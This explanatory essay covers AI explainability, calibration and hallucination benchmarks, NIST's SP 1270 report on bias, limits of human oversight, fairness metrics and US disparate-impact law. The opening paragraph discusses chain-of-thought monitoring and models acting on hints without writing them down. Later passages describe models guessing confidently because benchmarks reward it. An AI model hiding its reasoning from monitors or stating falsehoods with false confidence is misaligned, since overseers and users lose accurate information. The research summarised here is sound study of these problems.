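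METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replied to the Anthropic study in a 2025 post titled *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. The argument is that someone monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour doesn't need a complete record of its computation, as long as signs of the behaviour usually appear in the chain of thought. This is a good argument for monitoring, especially since a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down but may need to write out many steps to work through a complicated plan. It doesn't help the refused applicant much, because the one factor missing from her explanation might be the one the law forbids.

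### Knowing when not to answer

NISTIR 8312 does not review tests of knowledge limits because Phillips and colleagues found little research on them. There is much more research now, mostly on language models that confidently state falsehoods, or "hallucinate".

A system can decline to answer when its confidence is low only if its confidence is meaningful. A calibrated system is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. One common measure is the Brier score,

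$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the reported confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.16 if it always reports 80% and 0.20 if it always reports 100%.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private questions with four options each. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guessed at random and reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were the best, at 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini, was not the best calibrated,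 but its score was the same as Claude's to three decimal places. The clearer evidence that calibration does not simply improve with time is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367, worse than older Google models.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give two reasons why models guess. The first is that some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from many examples but can't work out a stranger's birthday. They prove that, under simplified conditions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first phase of training, even if the text contains no errors.

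Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave only partial credit.

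They propose telling the model in the prompt how much a wrong answer costs. If the penalty is $t/(1-t)$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can then expect to score −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain.

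*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, including abstaining.

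The evidence on incentives is fairly good. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On 4,326 factual questions, this reduced the number of both wrong and right answers, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would leave it out.

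Some rankings now penalise wrong answers. When the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its AA-Omniscience benchmark, the best models scored only slightly above zero because they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. In late 2026, the firm listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but scored 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly.

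Developers' published figures can change with how they are measured. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed the model's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, and its predecessor's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance.

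Stating the penalty has worked less well than changing the rankings. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), the four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than they would have by never answering.

Moon then tested 12 versions of smaller open models. At a threshold of 0.75, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Abstention depended on the wording of the prompt and hardly on the threshold, so a high abstention rate does not show that a model can identify the questions it is likely to get wrong.

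A developer can instead have separate software decide whether to answer by comparing the model's confidence with the threshold, much as NIST's bird-identification program would. Raising the threshold then never makes the system answer more questions. But the software first has to convert the model's raw confidence into a realistic probability, using questions with known answers. When Moon worked out this conversion on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the system did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than the models had with the "I abstain" instruction.

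## Three sources of bias and the limits of human oversight

Software can explain its decisions accurately, decline to answer when it is unsure, and still treat people unfairly. In SP 1270, NIST's report on bias, Schwartz and colleagues argue that companies look for bias mainly in data and algorithms, and tend to overlook the institutions that use a system and the people who build and operate it.

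In statistics, bias is error that consistently pushes results in one direction, unlike random error, which averages out. Schwartz and colleagues quote a definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth". Two commenters, the firm OneSpan and a Japanese standards committee, could not find this definition in the ISO document that the draft cited. Kathy Rondon, who works on data governance, raised the deeper problem that the truth may itself be discriminatory. If a company has always promoted men faster than equally good women, a program that predicts faster promotion for men is accurate, and therefore unbiased by this definition. The final report keeps the definition but warns that even a perfectly accurate system can contribute to harm.

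### The three categories

Systemic bias comes from institutional procedures that favour some groups over others. It can arise when most people follow the existing rules, even if nobody involved is prejudiced. For example, a company that accepts applications only through a website that doesn't work with screen readers will shut out many blind applicants.

Statistical and computational bias arises when data does not represent the population, or when a model simplifies the data badly. An online questionnaire, for example, leaves out people who are not online. Human bias comes from mental shortcuts such as anchoring, in which people adjust too little from the first number they see. These shortcuts are often useful, but people use them without noticing, so Schwartz and colleagues doubt that telling people about their biases is enough to control them.

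All three kinds of bias can occur without intent, so an employer cannot rule out bias by showing that nobody meant to discriminate. Testing the software alone is not enough either, because only one of the three kinds is mainly about data and computation.

The report's chart of the categories lists 24 statistical biases and 24 human ones, but only three systemic ones (historical, societal and institutional). The systemic category is therefore the least developed, although the authors say it is one of the two that people overlook. The glossary behind the chart also defines "concept drift" and "emergent bias" in exactly the same words, as the use of a system outside its planned domain. But machine learning researchers normally use "concept drift" to mean a change over time in how inputs relate to the right answers.

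### One hiring program from idea to use

Schwartz and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into three stages: pre-design, design and development, and deployment, with testing and evaluation throughout.

In pre-design, the company decides what the problem is, whether it needs AI and what data to use. Its managers see that many new workers quit, and assume that software can identify the applicants who will stay. If they never ask whether people quit because of low pay, that is a human bias in how they framed the problem. The company uses its ten years of personnel records because it already has them. If supervisors gave the best shifts to their friends' relatives, the records will show those workers staying longest, which is a systemic bias. The records also don't show how rejected applicants would have done, which is a statistical bias.

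During design and development, the team uses stand-ins for "employment suitability", such as time in the last job, because no database records it directly. The team also adds distance from the warehouse because people with long commutes quit more often. Using distance can disadvantage whole neighbourhoods, and using time in the last job can disadvantage people who lost work because they had no reliable transport. The team then chooses the most accurate model, which is not necessarily the least harmful.

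Testing at this stage should also check what the program responds to. The German broadcaster BR24 examined a system that was supposed to assess job candidates' personalities from video, and found that it gave them higher scores if they wore glasses or had a bookshelf behind them.

In deployment, a recruiter receives a ranked list and probably reads the top most carefully. The recruiter may also accept a score more readily when it matches an existing stereotype, which Schwartz and colleagues call selective adherence. If the company retrains the program on the people it hired, the new data will contain no evidence that the program was wrong about the neighbourhoods it rejected. Managers may also start using the scores for promotions, a use nobody tested. Similarly, several American cities used an algorithm to help allocate housing to homeless people. Its developers had built it for initial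 screening, and they began to phase it out after cities used it as a full assessment.

The biases can compound. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally able, but the old records reduce group B's chance of selection to 90% of group A's. The commuting data then reduces it by another tenth, and so do the recruiters' choices:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.73.$$

US enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An audit of the software alone would find a ratio of 81%, just above that threshold, while the whole hiring process has a ratio of 73%. The biases do not have to multiply like this, and a recruiter who noticed the problem could offset some of it. But an auditor would have to examine the recruiters' decisions to learn whether they added to the software's bias or offset it.

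### The socio-technical approach

This is the main argument for what Schwartz and colleagues call a socio-technical approach, which treats the software, the people who use it, the organisation that commissioned it, and the values and behaviour recorded in its data as one system. Under this approach, the company in the warehouse example would study its recruiters and shift assignments, and ask whether it needed the program at all.

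They contrast this with techno-solutionism, the belief that the right code can solve any problem, even a social or political one. One safeguard they suggest comes from the way banks manage their mathematical models. An organisation writes down the real-world value it expects from a system and reviews that statement later. If the warehouse had to write "fewer people will quit", someone might compare the program with a pay rise as a way to keep staff.

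The McNamara fallacy is the belief that quantitative information is more valuable than any other kind. It is named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who relied heavily on statistics during the Vietnam War. The warehouse commits this fallacy by ranking workers on lost hours, which it can count, and ignoring whether they help train new colleagues, which it never recorded.

This warning is awkward for NIST, which usually works by turning vague qualities into scores. Schwartz and colleagues accept that techniques for measuring socio-technical factors still have to be developed, and say that NIST will work on guidelines. Until those exist, outsiders will have trouble disproving a company's claim that it took a socio-technical approach.

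### Why a human in the loop is not oversight

A common remedy for all these problems is to put a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the software's output or makes the final decision. Schwartz and colleagues cite American guidance on medical devices, automated driving and military AI that relies on human involvement to reduce risk. They object that a person does not become a competent overseer "simply by virtue of being human".

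People often defer to automation. A recruiter who finds it stressful to judge strangers may be relieved to have a score, and may treat it as objective because it is a number. Others can use the score selectively, citing a low score as an acceptable reason to reject an applicant they already doubt but overruling one for someone they like. In both cases, the company's records will show that a human approved the decision.

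The reviewers are also rarely trained for the job. A doctor who uses a diagnostic program knows medicine but usually didn't help design the program and may not know what data it learned from. Organisations often fail to say whether the doctor or the program has authority over the result. Experts and developers may also trust each other too much, with the experts assuming that the developers have validated the software and the developers assuming that the experts' methods are sound.

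Schwartz and colleagues conclude that relying on professionals to keep automated processes in check "is not a viable approach". Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They acknowledge that most research on people working with automation predates the wide use of machine learning, and that the ways humans can help are still understudied. Apostol Vassilev, a co-author, was more cautious in FedScoop's *NIST takes socio-technical approach to AI bias en route to management standard*, calling it "an open question" whether human and machine biases weaken or amplify each other.

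The apartment-pricing experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the success of human review depends partly on procedure. People who could see the model's formula caught its mistakes better when they made their own estimates first. This fits SP 1270's qualification that optimistic expectations of human overseers fail "without significant procedural and cultural support". But experiments on apartment pricing are weak evidence about how recruiters treat different groups of applicants.

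The draft report, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), also included a counterexample. University staff who received software's risk scores for students distrusted the scores, said they did not understand how the software calculated them, and warned of racial bias. The study was small, and Emily Hadley of the research institute RTI International pointed out that the draft had mistaken advisers and faculty for admissions officials. The final version omits the episode, although the staff did what Schwartz and colleagues say users cannot be relied on to do.

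Simple arithmetic shows why even a fairly good reviewer may add little. Let $e$ be the share of the program's decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and $w$ the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

$$c\,e > w\,(1-e).$$

Suppose the program makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong, and the reviewer corrects half of those. The benefit disappears if the reviewer also overturns 50 of the 900 right decisions, or about 5.6%. If the program gets only 10 wrong and the reviewer again corrects half, the benefit disappears after overturning just 5 of the 990 right decisions, or about 0.5%. A more accurate program therefore needs a more careful reviewer, even though attention is likely to drift when mistakes are rare. Reviewers can also reduce errors while increasing bias, if most of the wrongly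 rejected applicants they approve come from one group.

Schwartz and colleagues recommend other controls, many of which banks already use. One is "effective challenge", in which experts with the authority to change a system question how its developers built it. Another is "three lines of defence", with separate teams for development, risk management and auditing. They also want organisations to monitor a system's results after release, let people appeal against decisions, make a named person or team responsible for bias, and link pay and promotion to managing risk.

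These controls also depend on people, but those people have more information and power than a recruiter. A team with a year of results can see that the program rejects applicants from one neighbourhood twice as often as those from another, which is hard to notice when reviewing one applicant at a time. The team needs data on applicants' race, sex or age to check for many kinds of bias, but the report notes that privacy law may restrict collecting it.

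### From the draft to the final report

The final report is very different from the draft, which NIST published in June 2021 after a review of 313 books, articles and reports. NIST extended the comment period on the draft by five weeks, to 10 September (NIST, 2021). Elham Tabassi, a co-author, said NIST wanted to hear from sociologists, lawyers and people from marginalised communities as well as developers.

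| | June 2021 draft | March 2022 report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 pages | 86 pages |
| Authors | Reva Schwartz and three others | Schwartz and five new co-authors |
| Properties needed for trust | "Technical characteristics" | "Technical and socio-technical characteristics" |
| List of biases | Alphabetical glossary | Glossary, plus a chart with three categories |
| Lifecycle | Three stages | Four, with testing throughout |
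| Human oversight | A short passage under deployment | A longer critique, with guidance |
| Governance | Mostly left to later guidance | A section on monitoring, appeals and accountability |
| Discrimination law | A few legal terms | A section on how US law treats bias |

The draft proposed managing bias across all uses of AI instead of one use at a time. Center for Democracy & Technology (2021) addressed this "context-agnostic approach" first in its comments. A trade group for makers of medical scanners also wanted a separate approach for each sector. It said the draft's claims about untested AI were false for its members, whose products the Food and Drug Administration reviews. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, wanted policing treated separately too, but because it considered police AI too dangerous for general advice.

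When NIST announced the final version, Schwartz said that "context is everything" and that the new emphasis on society was the main change. The report makes this change only partly, because it still calls for techniques that organisations can apply in any industry.

### Whether to build a system at all

The *Comment of 20 Civil Rights and Community-Based Organizations* (2021) was the most hostile response, calling NIST's focus on fixing the algorithm "unhelpful and dangerously idealistic". The organisations wrote that police officers in many cities edit photographs before running a face recognition search, which a test of the algorithm would not detect. They also argued that no unbiased dataset exists for American policing, so developers cannot fix a crime-prediction program by finding more balanced data. In their view, nobody should build certain systems, just as nobody should build chemical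 or biological weapons.

This was partly unfair to the draft, which had discussed institutional bias and said that developers should reject some projects outright. These included "extreme cases" such as fraud and pseudoscience, and also projects that were technically flawed or based on a badly framed problem. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which also signed the joint letter, replied that pseudoscience was typical of police AI, not an extreme case.

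The final version drops the word "extreme" and describes a real case in which the Chicago police withdrew a program that predicted who might be involved in gun violence. It also drops the draft's warning that building decision tools for settings "already known to be discriminatory" is an obvious risk. Most of its reasons for rejecting a system are still faults in the technology, testing or marketing, so it is unclear whether they would justify rejecting a program that worked as advertised in a discriminatory police department.

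The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, had asked NIST for clear indicators of when a high-risk system should not be deployed, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had asked for a way to decide when bias becomes intolerable. NIST provided neither, which was the most important omission because a company that follows every recommendation in SP 1270 still has no rule for when not to deploy a system. NIST cannot ban a product, but it could have described the conditions under which it would advise against one.

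### Whose bias, and whose trust

The ACLU (2021) called the draft "overly tech-determinist" and said it confused the users of a system with the people affected by it. When a child welfare agency uses software to screen reports of abuse, the user is an agency employee, and the people affected include the family, who may lose a child. In the final report, Schwartz and colleagues strongly recommend consulting communities that may be affected before deciding to build a system.

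The ACLU objected to the draft's aim to "cultivate trust in AI systems" because it seemed to make distrust the public's problem, when institutions should first prove that they deserve trust. The final report kept that phrase. It also kept a claim that "trusted institutions" in areas such as criminal justice had adopted these tools, although the ACLU had cited a poll in which only 20% of Americans expressed much confidence in the criminal justice system.

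Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, objected that the draft's glossary defined societal bias partly as "an adaptable byproduct of human cognition". He argued that such biases are products of identifiable social hierarchies, and that sexism is not a by-product. The difference affects the remedy. A company might train recruiters or hide applicants' names if sexism in hiring comes from how recruiters think, but it may have to change who sets the criteria and who gets promoted if the sexism comes from who holds power in the company.

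Schwartz and colleagues removed the line and placed societal bias in the systemic category. Historical bias had meant training a model on past decisions that might be biased, and they redefined it as long-standing bias in society itself. But their new definition of societal bias, which they say often consists of stereotypes, leaves out power and hierarchy, so it addresses only part of Zajko's objection.

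### Uses that nobody planned

The draft warned that a tool's purpose can drift once it goes "off-road", meaning people use it in ways its designers did not foresee. Doug Verret, an engineer and life fellow of the professional body IEEE, took this to mean that engineers should design for such uses, which he called "utter folly" because the possibilities are infinite. Engineers build to a specification, he wrote, and cannot protect everyone from abuse of the result.

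He was right that nobody can foresee every use, but developers can state which uses they have tested, watch for others and withdraw support, as the developers of the housing algorithm began to do. The final version replaces "off-road" with "off-label", the medical term for prescribing a drug for an unapproved purpose, and advises caution about such uses, especially where the stakes are high. It still says that validation includes making sure nobody uses a system in unintended ways, which a developer can't guarantee after selling the software.

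Verret also noted that dividing the lifecycle into stages could hide biases that arise between them. Continuous testing partly addresses this problem. BSA, a software industry group, had asked NIST to map each bias to the stage where it usually appears. NIST did not do this, so developers have to work out which of the dozens of listed biases to check for and when.

### What the legal section added

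The new section on American law covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact is when a seemingly neutral policy, such as preferring applicants who live nearby, disproportionately harms a protected group. Disparate impact doesn't depend on intent, so it more closely matches the report's three categories.

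Federal appeals courts are split on whether a plaintiff trying to prove disparate impact must show that a disparity is large enough to matter in practice, as well as statistically significant. The disagreement matters more for software, which can process enormous numbers of people. If a program selects 50% of 100,000 applicants from one group and 49.5% of 100,000 from another, the gap is statistically significant by the usual standard, but many people would consider it trivial.

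The Information Technology Industry Council had asked NIST for technical guidance on testing for disparate impact and for help getting federal agencies to agree on what they expect. The section describes the law but states that it is not legal guidance. John Raffensperger, another commenter, wanted a regulator to certify developers, much as states certify civil engineers. NIST could not have certified developers without new powers from Congress. Raffensperger illustrated the need for legal constraints with an imaginary AI that makes paperclips.

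Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may break the law by "screening out" one person whose disability causes a poor result on an assessment, even if disabled applicants as a group score well. For example, an applicant with a speech impairment might fail an automated video interview that most other disabled applicants pass. Many tests of bias, such as comparing groups' average scores, would miss this problem. The employer may have to offer that applicant a different kind of interview.

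## How bias is measured and corrected

The warehouse in the previous section wanted to hire suitable workers, but its records contained only things like lost hours and time in the last job. Schwartz and colleagues call these stand-ins proxies. If a proxy is less accurate for one group than for another, a program can predict the proxy accurately and still treat that group unfairly. A test for bias can easily miss this, because the tester often has only the same proxy to check the predictions against.

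### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The clearest example in SP 1270 comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type scored about 200 million people a year. The study used 2013–2015 records from one large academic hospital, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

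At the 97th percentile of the program's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The program did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, about equally accurately for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so a program that predicted cost correctly was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

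SP 1270 attributes this to insufficient access to health care. All the patients had insurance, so the barriers must have been less obvious. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest transport, the demands of jobs and child care, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

To measure the bias, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure relies on how ill everyone turned out to be, which can't be known in advance. The results from new programs the researchers trained on the hospital's data are a more realistic guide. The top group was 14.1% Black when the program predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic illness. The group selected by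 predicted illness accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, 12.1% compared with 16.5%, which matters if the hospital's main aim is to save money.

The doctors' review barely raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled, which was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of scores. This supports the doubts about human oversight raised in SP 1270 better than most of the evidence cited there, because it comes from professionals doing their normal work.

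### A job advertisement that fewer women saw

SP 1270 also cites *Algorithmic Bias?*, in which Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) worked with a small careers website to advertise careers in science, technology, engineering and maths on Facebook. They ran the same advertisement in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to adults of both sexes. Facebook's software, which made no judgment about anyone's merits, showed it to over 20% more men than women. The gap was wider in mid-career, with men aged 35 to 44 seeing it about 45% more often than women of the same age.

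Women's behaviour did not explain why the advertisement reached fewer of them than men. Women who saw it were more likely to click on it (0.167% of views, against 0.131% for men), and they used Facebook at least as much as men did. The gap was also not reliably smaller in countries where more women had jobs or schooling. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that the cause was price. Advertisers bid against each other for each viewer, and women are more expensive to reach, probably because they make more of the decisions about household purchases. Software that selects the cheapest views will therefore show an advertisement to more men. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers could not observe the auctions, but they found the same imbalance on three other advertising platforms.

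The website was meant to inform both sexes, but the software was designed to get cheap views. Publishing the code would not have warned a regulator, because it would have contained only a rule for keeping costs down. Schwartz and colleagues repeat this argument, but elsewhere in SP 1270 they exaggerate the result, writing that the women "never saw" the advertisements, although women saw them almost two million times.

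### Construct validity

A measure has construct validity if it measures what its user intends. SP 1270 asks developers to demonstrate this, and warns that variables with names such as "hireability" and "criminality" can be a sign of badly designed research. It gives little detail on how to demonstrate validity, but the health study is a good model. Obermeyer's team compared the program's scores with evidence that did not depend on spending, including blood pressure and laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the same score, Black patients were in worse health on these measures too.

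An employer would find this harder, because no objective test shows who is a good employee. It could compare its program's scores with supervisors' later assessments, but the supervisors may have biases of their own. Its best option is to use several measures that are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

### Three definitions of fairness

Once a developer has a reasonable measure of the outcome, they can compare groups in several ways. In the table below, $G$ is a person's group, $R$ is the program's score, $D$ is 1 if the program selects or flags the person, and $Y$ is 1 if the predicted outcome happens.

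| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people selected | $P(D=1 \mid G)$ |
| Equal error rates | The share of true negatives wrongly flagged, and the share of true positives missed | $P(D=1 \mid Y=0, G)$ and $P(D=0 \mid Y=1, G)$ |
| Calibration | Among people with the same score, the share for whom the outcome happens | $P(Y=1 \mid R, G)$ |

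Demographic parity needs no information about outcomes. The other two measures need it, so any fault in the recorded $Y$ affects them. The health program was well calibrated with cost as $Y$ but badly calibrated with illness as $Y$.

The four-fifths rule is a loose version of demographic parity. If an employer selects 60% of applicants from one group and 42% from another, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.42}{0.60} = 0.70,$$

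which is below 0.80 and so counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is easy to apply but rather crude. Suppose there are ten applicants from each group and the employer selects six and four. The ratio is 0.67, but choosing one more person from the second group would raise it to 0.83. This is why courts also look at statistical significance. The ratio can hide large differences as well. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a background check, the ratio is a comfortable 0.92, although people in the second group fail five times as often.

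### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose a court uses a program to flag defendants who are likely to be arrested again. Let $p$, the base rate, be the share of a group who will be arrested again. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of those people whom the program does not flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct. Requiring equal PPV across groups is weaker than requiring full calibration, but it is enough to cause a conflict.

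Correct flags make up $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones, and all the wrong flags fall on the $1-p$ who will not be arrested again. Their false positive rate is therefore

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR}).$$

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but $p$ differs, the false positive rates have to differ. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the results for 1,000 people in each group are:

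| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will be arrested again | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Will not be arrested again | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In both groups, 80% of the people flagged are later arrested (a PPV of 0.8), and the program flags the same share of those who will be arrested. Yet among people who won't be arrested, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The program also fails demographic parity, since it flags half of group A and a fifth of group B. If the developer required a false positive rate of 5% in both groups and kept the PPV at 0.8, the program would miss 80% of the future arrests in group A.

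The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program makes no mistakes. SP 1270 acknowledges that some fairness criteria cannot be met at the same time except in special cases, and it does not recommend one over the others. It says that the right definition of fairness depends on the context. This is true, but a company could exploit it by calculating several metrics and publishing only the one it passes. SP 1270 warns about a similar practice in research, data dredging, which means testing so many hypotheses that one looks significant by chance. Asking companies to choose and justify a metric before they see the results would be a sensible safeguard.

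The calculation also assumes that arrests accurately record who offends. If the police watch group A more closely, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and the court's trade-off may be partly an artefact of its data.

### Correcting a model

Schwartz and colleagues sort corrections by when a developer applies them. Pre-processing changes the training data. For example, the warehouse could give extra weight to the records of good workers from a group that its supervisors had treated badly.

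In-processing changes the training itself. The developer can add a penalty to the loss function described earlier:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,\lvert s_a - s_b \rvert,$$

where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the two groups' selection rates. A larger $\lambda$ brings the rates closer together, usually at some cost in accuracy.

Post-processing changes a model's outputs without changing the model, for instance by setting a pass mark of 70 for one group and 65 for another. It is the only one of the three methods that works on a finished model whose owner does not allow retraining, and Schwartz and colleagues suggest it may be useful for adapting language models.

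None of these methods corrects a bad proxy. If a hospital set separate cutoffs so that its cost-predicting program chose equal shares of Black and White patients, more Black patients would get help, but within each group the program would still choose the people with the highest predicted costs, not the sickest. Obermeyer's team got better results by changing what the program predicted.

Most of these methods also carry a legal risk in the United States. They use people's race or sex to change how a system treats them, which can be disparate treatment even if the purpose is to reduce bias. Since 1991, federal law has barred employers from using different cutoff scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, so the two pass marks above would be illegal in hiring. SP 1270 cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results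 of a promotion exam because the results differed by race.

Lenders and employers therefore tend to adjust a model's inputs or settings and see whether the disparity shrinks. If commuting distance adds little accuracy but excludes many people from one neighbourhood, the warehouse can drop it. To check the effect, the company still has to know each applicant's group. Many companies estimate this from surnames and addresses, which are also proxies.

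Lambrecht and Tucker tried to balance their audience by running one campaign for men and another for women, but the platform rejected this because federal law does not allow a job advertisement to target one sex. The law thus blocked their attempt to correct an imbalance it had not prevented. They suggest that platforms could let advertisers choose to show a campaign equally to men and women.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

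SP 1270 advises companies to keep their efforts to reduce bias in line with accepted legal standards. Those standards were fairly stable in 2022, but an executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (Federal Register, 2025).

On 15 September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to Dorsey's *Disparate Impact Liability* (2025). In December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor departments did the same by July 2026. The Department of Health and Human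 Services followed on 24 July, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. A hospital that used a cost-based program like the one Obermeyer studied would now violate those regulations only if it meant to discriminate.

Employment is covered by a different part of the Act, Title VII, where Congress itself wrote the rules on disparate impact. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unlawful. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) summarises one of the opinion's arguments, that the guidelines may press employers to consider race to avoid being sued. A former EEOC judge told HR Dive in 2025 that the executive order violated federal law.

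The law firm Ogletree points out that neither an agency nor a legal opinion can repeal Title VII. Employees can still sue over disparate impact, and so can many state agencies under their own laws. But the Supreme Court ruled out private disparate-impact lawsuits under Title VI in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, so federal agencies were the main enforcers of that law.

The four-fifths rule may also be rescinded. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts. Final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The EEOC had not issued a final rule when National Law Review described the plan, and other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed to stop requiring employers to report their workers' race and sex, which would remove a source of data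 on disparities.

These changes weaken the incentive to test for bias, but the new regulations still allow statistics on unequal outcomes to help prove intentional discrimination. An employer that finds a disparity and does nothing has therefore created evidence against itself. Ogletree advises employers to continue their analyses, but under the direction of lawyers so that the results stay confidential. That may be good legal advice, but it works against SP 1270's recommendations that organisations document their tests and share information about bias.

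### NIST's test of face recognition

NIST measured bias on a large scale before it wrote about the social causes. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (NISTIR 8280), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 mostly commercial face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. They used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from four government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs and pictures taken at border crossings. The mugshots came with a record of each person's race. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

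A face recognition algorithm converts each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. In one-to-one verification, such as unlocking a phone, the system compares a face with a single stored image. In one-to-many identification, it searches a database.

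False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

| Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|
| Region of birth, false positives | Highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia; lowest for Eastern Europeans |
| Race in US mugshots, false positives | Highest for American Indians; also raised for African Americans and Asians |
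| Sex, false positives | 2 to 5 times higher for women in most algorithms |
| Age, false positives | Highest for the oldest adults and youngest children |
| Race in US mugshots, false negatives | Higher for Asians and American Indians; lowest for Black people |
| Border photographs, false negatives | Generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean |

The researchers used the same threshold for everyone, as nearly all real systems do. Many academic studies instead adjusted the threshold until each group had the same false positive rate and then compared false negatives, which concealed the larger problem of unequal false positives. A hundredfold difference in false positive rates can mean that a system wrongly accepts one impostor in 10,000 from one country and one in 100 from another. This difference would pass the four-fifths rule if the rule were applied to correct rejection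 rates, which are 99.99% and 99%.

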